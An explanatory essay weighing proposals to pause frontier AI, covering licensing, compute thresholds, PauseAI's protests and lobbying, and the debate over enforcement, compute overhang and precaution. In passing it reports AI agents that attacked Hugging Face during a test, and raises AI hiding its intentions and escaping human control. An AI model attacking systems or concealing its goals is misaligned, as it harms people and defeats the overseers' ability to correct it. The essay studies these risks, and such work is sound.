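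Commenters on Elmore's 2023 essay debated whether developers would have to prove that AI in general is safe under a pause, but only that a particular system is safe under licensing. Proving one system safe sounds much more manageable. Aviation regulators require a manufacturer to show that a particular aircraft is safe, rather than flying in general, and the manufacturer can use a prototype, test flights and records of earlier crashes.

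The comparison supports licensing only if somebody can build and test the prototype safely. PauseAI thinks training a powerful enough model may itself be dangerous, so the developer would have to show that the system would be safe before it exists. At that stage there is little to examine except the training plan and the general theory of why such plans produce safe systems. Nobody has a theory good enough for a guarantee, so for now licensing under PauseAI's standard would stop the same training runs as a pause.

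PauseAI's proposed treaty is a licensing scheme, since its agency would approve individual training runs. Licensing and a blanket pause would have different results only if the science improved. A licensing agency could then approve the first developer with a convincing case, whereas under a blanket pause governments would first have to agree that the whole class of systems was ready. Licensing is the better way to end a pause, provided the agency can resist pressure to lower its standard.

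### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Yudkowsky wanted the cap to fall over time because training methods keep improving, which could weaken a fixed cap quickly. Suppose governments set the limit at 10^25 FLOP and the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. After three years, a model that originally took 10^25 FLOP to train would take 10^25 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^23, which is less than 4% of the limit. A developer who used the full 10^25 FLOP could then train a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10^26 when the limit was set.

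The result depends heavily on the rate. If the computation needed halved each year, the same model would take 1.25 × 10^24 operations after three years, and if it fell tenfold a year, 10^22. At the middle rate, a threefold fall each year, the requirement would drop to about 1.7 × 10^20 operations after ten years, which a single graphics card doing 10^14 operations a second could complete in 20 days. Nobody knows whether progress would continue like that for a decade, but if it did, a rule meant for giant data centres could end up having to cover home computers.

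The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* proposes lowering the threshold over time, as MIRI does. PauseAI's test of expected capability also offers some protection, since it would cover a model as capable as GPT-4 even if training it took very little computation. But developers would have to predict a model's capability before training it, and inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can check a prediction.

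In the longer term, PauseAI wants to slow the improvements themselves. It asks governments to consider limiting the publication of more efficient algorithms, and suggests using the methods they already use against illegal pornography. The comparison is weak because a moderator can usually recognise an illegal image, while an efficiency method may be a page of mathematics that another researcher discovers independently. Nobody needs illegal images for legitimate work either, but PauseAI's own example of an efficient algorithm, the design behind nearly all recent language models, is also useful in translation and biology. A publication ban would still let companies secretly use what they discovered, and outside safety researchers would know less about how the most advanced systems worked.

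The proposal would also have governments consider limits on hardware, including chip design, the machines that print circuits, and new kinds of computer such as quantum computers. Better chips also improve weather forecasts, medical research and telephones, so the exemption for narrow AI would protect less than it seems to, and people would give up a lot by being this careful. PauseAI presents these limits as preparation for a time when training a superintelligence might cost only a few thousand dollars. They are the least attractive part of the proposal, but a pause lasting decades would probably need something like them.

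### From two protesters to about a thousand

Only Miller and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, attended PauseAI's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in May 2023, according to Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. PauseAI's list of events records that year's demands. In May and June, protesters in London and Brussels called for a summit on pausing AI. In July they went to the Foreign Office in London to ask for the UN Security Council to halt the largest training runs. On 21 October the movement called protests in seven cities, from San Francisco to Melbourne. On 1 November it went to Bletchley Park, where Britain was holding a summit on AI safety rather than on the pause protesters had demanded.

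Growth was slow for the next two years. In early 2025 the British chapter had still never had 50 people at a protest. In December 2025 protesters in Amsterdam urged the Dutch government and ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, to stop supplying companies that are developing superintelligence. They were trying to apply the treaty's supply-chain idea without a treaty. On 23 February 2026 PauseAI called a demonstration in Brussels to ask the EU to open treaty negotiations, timed to follow a conference inside the European Parliament (PauseAI, 2026).

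Five days later, a much larger march in London passed the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. The marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause, as Demis Hassabis had already done in principle. PauseAI's press release (2026) counted more than 300 people, while the movement's website later gave 500. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a news report from the march, explains that about 300 people were there at the peak and that 500 was the co-organisers' total for the whole day, including a discussion afterwards, so the lower figure is the better measure of the march.

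Some of the 300 marchers had come for reasons other than stopping superintelligence. The co-organiser, Pull the Plug, campaigns against the harms AI already causes, and Miller thought the two groups were there in equal numbers. Transformer interviewed illustrators who objected to AI companies copying their work and people worried about data centres' use of water. Critics and supporters of the 2023 letter had argued over whether present harms or future ones deserved attention, but at this march campaigners on both issues joined together. The coalition made the march bigger, but it also made the turnout a weaker measure of support for PauseAI's treaty.

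Events in September 2026 brought far more people to PauseAI. Evan Hubinger, who tests alignment methods at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and Jacob Coxon resigned from the company, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Foot reports that tens of thousands signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days. On 15 September, PauseAI protested at Downing Street to demand stronger safeguards (also covered in IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'*, 2026). In Berlin, it held one of Germany's first such rallies.

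The movement's largest rally so far took place on 21 November 2026. According to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, about 1,000 people demanded a moratorium until there are verifiable safety protocols and democratic controls. This figure is rough, because Mills doesn't say who counted the crowd and organisers' figures for the February march were somewhat high.

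Miller estimated early in the year that attendance was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown from 300 in February to roughly 720 by late November, and the reported turnout was higher. Miller hopes that a serious but survivable AI disaster will one day bring a million people to Westminster and force the prime minister to open talks on a global pause. At the estimated growth rate alone, going from 1,000 marchers to a million would take almost six years.

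A commenter put the chance of this scenario at about 0.5%, by multiplying a 50% chance that the doubling continues, a 10% chance of such a disaster and a 10% chance that the government gives way. Miller replied that the last two aren't independent, because a government frightened by a disaster is more likely to act, and put the chance of a disaster at 30%. If the government then had a 50% chance of giving way, the chance of the whole scenario would be 7.5%. These estimates are guesses, but Miller is right that treating the factors as independent makes the scenario look too unlikely.

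### Lobbying

PauseAI UK has had more success with politicians than its size would suggest. In August 2025 it published a letter in which more than 60 politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not given the government's AI Security Institute access to its model Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro, though the timing alone doesn't show that the letter was the cause.

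The chapter also proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety, held in December 2025, and drafted some of the speeches. Miller believes three MPs used its notes. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled the chapter's amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Only two MPs, one lord and a few staff came when the chapter screened a documentary about AI legislation in Parliament.

### The "Freeze AI Now" walkout

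Other groups organised the American walkout of 20 October 2026, although its demand sounds like PauseAI's. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports rallies in 50 cities and on college campuses. About two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. The organiser was Irreplaceable, a non-profit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unions launched that August. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including the Women's March and National Nurses United, but not PauseAI.

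The walkout also relied less on the precautionary principle. The protesters wanted development to stop so that the public and Congress could set rules, and some carried signs about data centres' water use. Their demand would let AI companies resume once voters had decided on the rules, even if nobody had proved the systems safe. Irreplaceable models itself on the nuclear freeze campaign, which brought a million people to Central Park in 1982.

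### Polls, turnout and policy

Far more people support a halt in polls than join protests for one. PauseAI's proposal puts American support for a pause at 64% to 69%, but doesn't give the wording of the questions. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) reports a 2023 British poll by YouGov and the campaign group ControlAI, in which 74% thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human abilities but only 60% endorsed a global ban on AI smarter than humans. A ban is the most direct way to prevent that, so the 14-point difference suggests that some people's support weakens when they hear a specific policy.

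Even 60% of British adults is more than 30 million people, and PauseAI has brought perhaps 1,000 of them out to protest. This suggests that few people care enough about AI to protest, but it doesn't show that the polls are wrong, because most people never march for causes they agree with. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) describes Benjamin Schmidt, who left a doctorate in bioinformatics to become an activist. Many of the 30 million may share the assumptions he had held for years, that nobody would be foolish enough to build a machine they couldn't control and that other people would deal with it if somebody did.

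Politicians have done more than the size of the protests would suggest, though other campaigners deserve much of the credit. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. That month the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence in Britain. Stan's (2026) *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter, published by ControlAI, asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. On the day of PauseAI's protest at Downing Street, Burnham's deputy, Louise Haigh, told a trade union congress that ministers needed to "heed the warnings" of the people developing AI.

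## Could a pause be enforced, and could it make things worse?

People who think AI might destroy the world still disagree about whether pausing it would help. In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the question. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, according to Scott Alexander's summary, *Pause For Thought* (2023), but they couldn't agree on whether a pause was possible or whether it would be good. Alexander, a blogger, sorted their opinions into five positions:

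- Simple pause: AI companies stop for a fixed time, such as the open letter's six months.
- Surgical pause: the leading companies stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for no longer than their lead over rivals allows.
- Regulatory pause: companies stop until governments have set up an agency to judge new systems.
- Total stop: nobody trains frontier models, for decades if necessary.
- No pause: development continues at its current rate.

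The organisers couldn't find anyone to defend the simple pause, although many participants had signed the open letter. David Manheim, who argued for a regulatory pause, concluded afterwards that the participants had very similar values and disagreed mostly in their predictions.

### When a pause reduces the risk

A pause might fail, and a failed pause might be worse than none. Counting both possibilities, a pause is worth having if

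p0 − [h × p1 + (1 − h) × p2] > d

Here p0 is the risk of catastrophe without a pause, p1 the risk if the pause holds, p2 the risk if it fails, and h the chance that it holds. The loss from delay, d, is a share of the future's value, so a delay that forfeits 2% of that value counts the same as a 2% chance of losing all of it.

To take invented numbers, suppose the risk is 0.20 without a pause, 0.10 if a pause holds and 0.25 if it fails. Ignoring the cost of delay, the pause breaks even when h is one third, because (1/3 × 0.10) + (2/3 × 0.25) = 0.20. Changing one number at a time moves the break-even point considerably:

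| Change to the invented example | Chance of holding needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| A pause that holds helps less (p1 = 0.15) | 50% |
| A failed pause does more harm (p2 = 0.35) | 60% |
| Delay costs 5% of what is at stake (d = 0.05) | 67% |
| A failed pause does no harm (p2 = 0.20) | Any chance is enough |

### Rivals and illegal laboratories

Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) was the debate's main case against pausing. Belrose doubted that every important country would sign a treaty, because each could gain wealth and military power by refusing or cheating. She expected the outcome to be more like the race for nuclear weapons than the ban on chemical weapons, which are far less useful than AI would be.

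She predicted that if only some Western countries paused, illegal laboratories there would secretly use computers abroad. The least careful researchers would work for companies in other countries, perhaps remotely, and the governments of those countries would invest heavily to get ahead. If she is right, h is lower and p2 is higher, because less careful developers would be doing more of the work.

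In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) compares enforcing a pause to ending tax havens. Governments would collect more tax if they all kept a high minimum rate on capital, but a country that undercuts the others attracts capital from them, and tax havens have survived repeated attempts to end them. A country that broke an AI pause might gain much more than a tax haven does.

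Manheim replied that treaties often do some good even when they fall short, and cited the bans on human cloning and ozone-destroying chemicals. Both sides could cite nuclear weapons, since several countries built them, but fewer than would have without international cooperation. After the debate, Manheim conceded that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued.

Illegal laboratories are a smaller problem than they seem, because one that rents computing power abroad needs a large data centre in a country that has many advanced chips and has refused to join the agreement. For now, whether a pause would hold depends mostly on the United States and China.

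Alexander had a good answer to the claim that China would never agree. Governments could negotiate a treaty and sign it only if enough other countries did. A failed negotiation would leave the risk about where it was, as in the last row of the table, so even a small chance of success would justify trying. A conditional treaty doesn't stop a country from signing and then cheating, which is why inspections matter so much in the treaties MIRI and PauseAI propose.

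Companies have the same trouble trusting one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a game theory example in which two people would both do better by cooperating, but each gains by betraying the other. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to coordinate. But antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and it isn't clear that regulators would allow this one.

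### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is computing power that builds up unused during a pause and could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of computation a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. Belrose calculated that if this continued, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty. Companies could then train far more powerful models almost at once, without first finding the faults in slightly weaker ones. She thought nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from jumps like this, so a pause could be dangerous even if everybody obeyed it.

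At the same rate, hardware would improve by only about 15% in six months, so the objection is much stronger against a long pause than against the one in the open letter. Companies would also keep buying chips during a pause, which would add to the overhang, though they would have less reason to buy them if they couldn't train larger models.

Governments could lift a pause gradually. Belrose accepted that this would help but doubted they would manage it, because rivals would be catching up and voters would be arguing about when to stop. She also criticised PauseAI for leaving hardware out of its plans, though its 2024 proposal raises the possibility of hardware limits, which would reduce the overhang. MIRI's plan to keep the chips under international supervision seems better suited to this problem, since inspectors could release computing power a little at a time.

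No pause has created an overhang so far, because no leading company has stopped training. The nearest evidence comes from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which uses a forecasting model to estimate the effect of a six-week delay in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If the company continued its research during the delay, dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later, though Lifland thinks the true delay would be slightly longer. If this is roughly right, a company that stopped training but continued research would soon make up most of the lost time.

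### Losing the lead, and safety research without strong models

If America paused and China didn't, China would catch up. A surgical pause is meant to avoid this. In Alexander's example, the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West pauses for slightly less than two years and still finishes first. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly suggested in an interview with ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead might spend six months of its lead on safety.

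But nobody knows exactly how long the American lead over China is or when AI will become dangerous. The United States might also end its pause early if it saw China catching up, and release the overhang when it was least ready. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead, so the United States would need an agreement with China. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers that America has other ways to slow China down and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The main disagreement is over how long the safety work will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and if he is right, the lead might be enough.

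Belrose also argued that a pause would harm safety research. Researchers learn by trying methods on real models and correcting what goes wrong, and under a pause they would have had nothing stronger than GPT-4 to test. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had no general AI system to study and relied mainly on theory, which she thought had achieved little and in some cases misled the field. But the few alignment researchers Alexander asked in 2023 told him they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4.

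This objection was much stronger in 2023 than it is now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) agrees that slowing down made little sense then, and compares studying the models of the time to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how AI goes wrong. Researchers could study them for a long time without anyone training a stronger one. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face revealed things nobody could have learned from GPT-4, so Belrose was right that some lessons need stronger models. This favours pausing later rather than in 2023, as supporters of a surgical pause had recommended.

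### A pause that never ends

Barnett, who later co-wrote a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. He defined such a pause as legal restrictions with no fixed end that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident was supposed to last three months, but became part of a plan to phase out nuclear power. He thought an AI pause would be even harder to end if companies had to prove their systems safe, because an AI might hide its intentions and nobody knew how to rule that out.

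The history of moratoria is mixed. The halt to recombinant DNA experiments ended soon after the Asilomar meeting. The American government stopped funding some gain-of-function research in 2014 and started again in 2017. Barnett counts nuclear testing among the temporary halts that became permanent, because a voluntary moratorium in 1958 led to a treaty in 1963. However, the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the treaty banned tests in the air, under water and in space but allowed them underground, where they were harder to detect. France and China didn't sign it and continued testing above ground.

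The test ban suggests that countries can keep to a limit if they can check one another. Such checks may be possible for AI while training needs huge data centres. The test ban also suggests that a treaty can survive some countries staying outside it. It remained useful despite French nuclear tests, but one country training a superintelligence could defeat the purpose of an AI pause.

Checking would also become harder as chips and methods improved and the thresholds weakened. Barnett cited an estimate that human-level AI might eventually need only about 10^24 operations to train, which cost about $1 million in 2023. He thought that preventing everyone from training such a system for more than a few decades would probably take a worldwide police state. Alexander found this unlikely, because people who were happy to ban frontier AI would stop supporting the ban when it extended to their laptops.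 A commenter on Barnett's essay similarly expected governments to give up the pause before accepting totalitarian rule. If they are right, a very long pause is more likely to collapse than to lead to tyranny, but a large overhang would have built up by then.

Elmore, of PauseAI US, objected that the critics took the development of AI for granted. She told Alexander in an email that campaigners mostly wanted a long pause, during which alignment might succeed or, if it proved impossible, people would at least stay alive. The lack of an end date is a defect only if safe AI is possible and the people enforcing the pause fail to recognise it.

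### The cost of delay

Barnett's other objection was that AI could make people far richer and help to cure ageing and disease, so every year of delay harms people. Alexander was more worried about what else might go wrong in the meantime. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. Without AI, he thought there was at least a 50% chance that within a century humanity would be dead, most likely from engineered diseases, or society would be in severe decline.

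If the 50% is spread evenly over the century and a pause would cut the risk from AI from 20% to 10%, the danger of waiting would cancel the benefit after about 17 years. The chance of surviving 17 years without AI would be about 89%, and multiplying that by the 90% chance of then surviving AI gives 80%, the same as with no pause. But Alexander expected the other dangers to take a few generations to become critical, which would make the first years of a pause safer than this calculation assumes. His 50% also includes decline, from which people could recover. He therefore remained open to surgical and regulatory pauses.

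The answer depends even more on how much future people count morally. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a utilitarian could accept a delay of over ten million years if it reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point, since so many lives might follow. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In a simple case, people would live another 40 years without superintelligence, and about 1,400 with it if there is no catastrophe. Building it then increases their expected lifespan unless the chance of catastrophe is above 97%, because 3% of 1,400 is about 40.

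This calculation depends mostly on the figure of 1,400 years, which is based on the assumption that a superintelligence would more or less end ageing. Even with that assumption, Bostrom often finds it best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when safety work is most useful. This is close to a surgical pause and very different from what PauseAI and MIRI want.

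### Whether precaution also forbids pausing

If waiting can also be dangerous, a strong precautionary principle seems to forbid that too. Cass Sunstein made this argument against the principle in general in *Laws of Fear* (2005). There are risks on all sides, so a rule against taking any unproven risk rules out regulating, not regulating and everything in between. Belrose makes a similar argument about the burden of proof. Since governments don't pause most new technologies, she concludes that people who want a moratorium should have to show that its benefits clearly outweigh its drawbacks.

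Philosophers have replied by narrowing the principle. Gardiner's conditions exclude far-fetched harms and cases where people would give up a lot by being careful. Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) adds a consistency test, under which a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also forbid it. If a vague suspicion of harm is enough to stop AI, a vague suspicion that a pause would cause harm is enough to stop the pause, and the rule is useless. Anyone using the principle has to set a higher standard of evidence and apply it to both AI and the pause.

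A six-month pause passes Steel's test fairly easily, because it is hard to describe a realistic way it could cause a catastrophe. A pause of several decades might not pass, since an overhang, a failure to prevent engineered pandemics or a war over enforcement could each be catastrophic. Sunstein's objection is therefore a good one against the longest pauses. It doesn't show that they are wrong, but it means their supporters have to compare the risks instead of relying on precaution alone.

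### What AI developers asked for in 2026

More than 1,200 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter from employees of frontier AI laboratories. The letter, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, asks the American government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let people control the pace of automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes this as a request for the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. This is more accurate than news reports that gave the impression that AI developers now supported a pause, such as ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which said the signatories had urged the government to slow AI development.

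Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September, calling for companies to slow down. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) reported that Musk agreed, that Altman promised to give independent evaluators the access Amodei had proposed, and that Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details needed work. But Amodei had also written in the essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

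He proposed instead that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Both delays are much shorter than the years Lifland thinks are necessary.

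Companies have also held back finished models. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests. A company will sometimes give up a product for safety, then, but OpenAI had already trained the model, and it released another, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought laboratories should go further and pause development itself if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

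Withholding a model from release protects the public from its misuse, but the company can still use it internally and train a stronger one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some wanted training to stop. Others were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. If the danger is losing control, halting training is a more relevant precaution than withholding a release, but no leading company has adopted it.

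Governments have made some progress. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account included a call to keep AI under human control. A hotline could help the two governments trust each other's reports, but a pause would also need limits on training and a way to inspect data centres. Neither government has announced an agreement on those.
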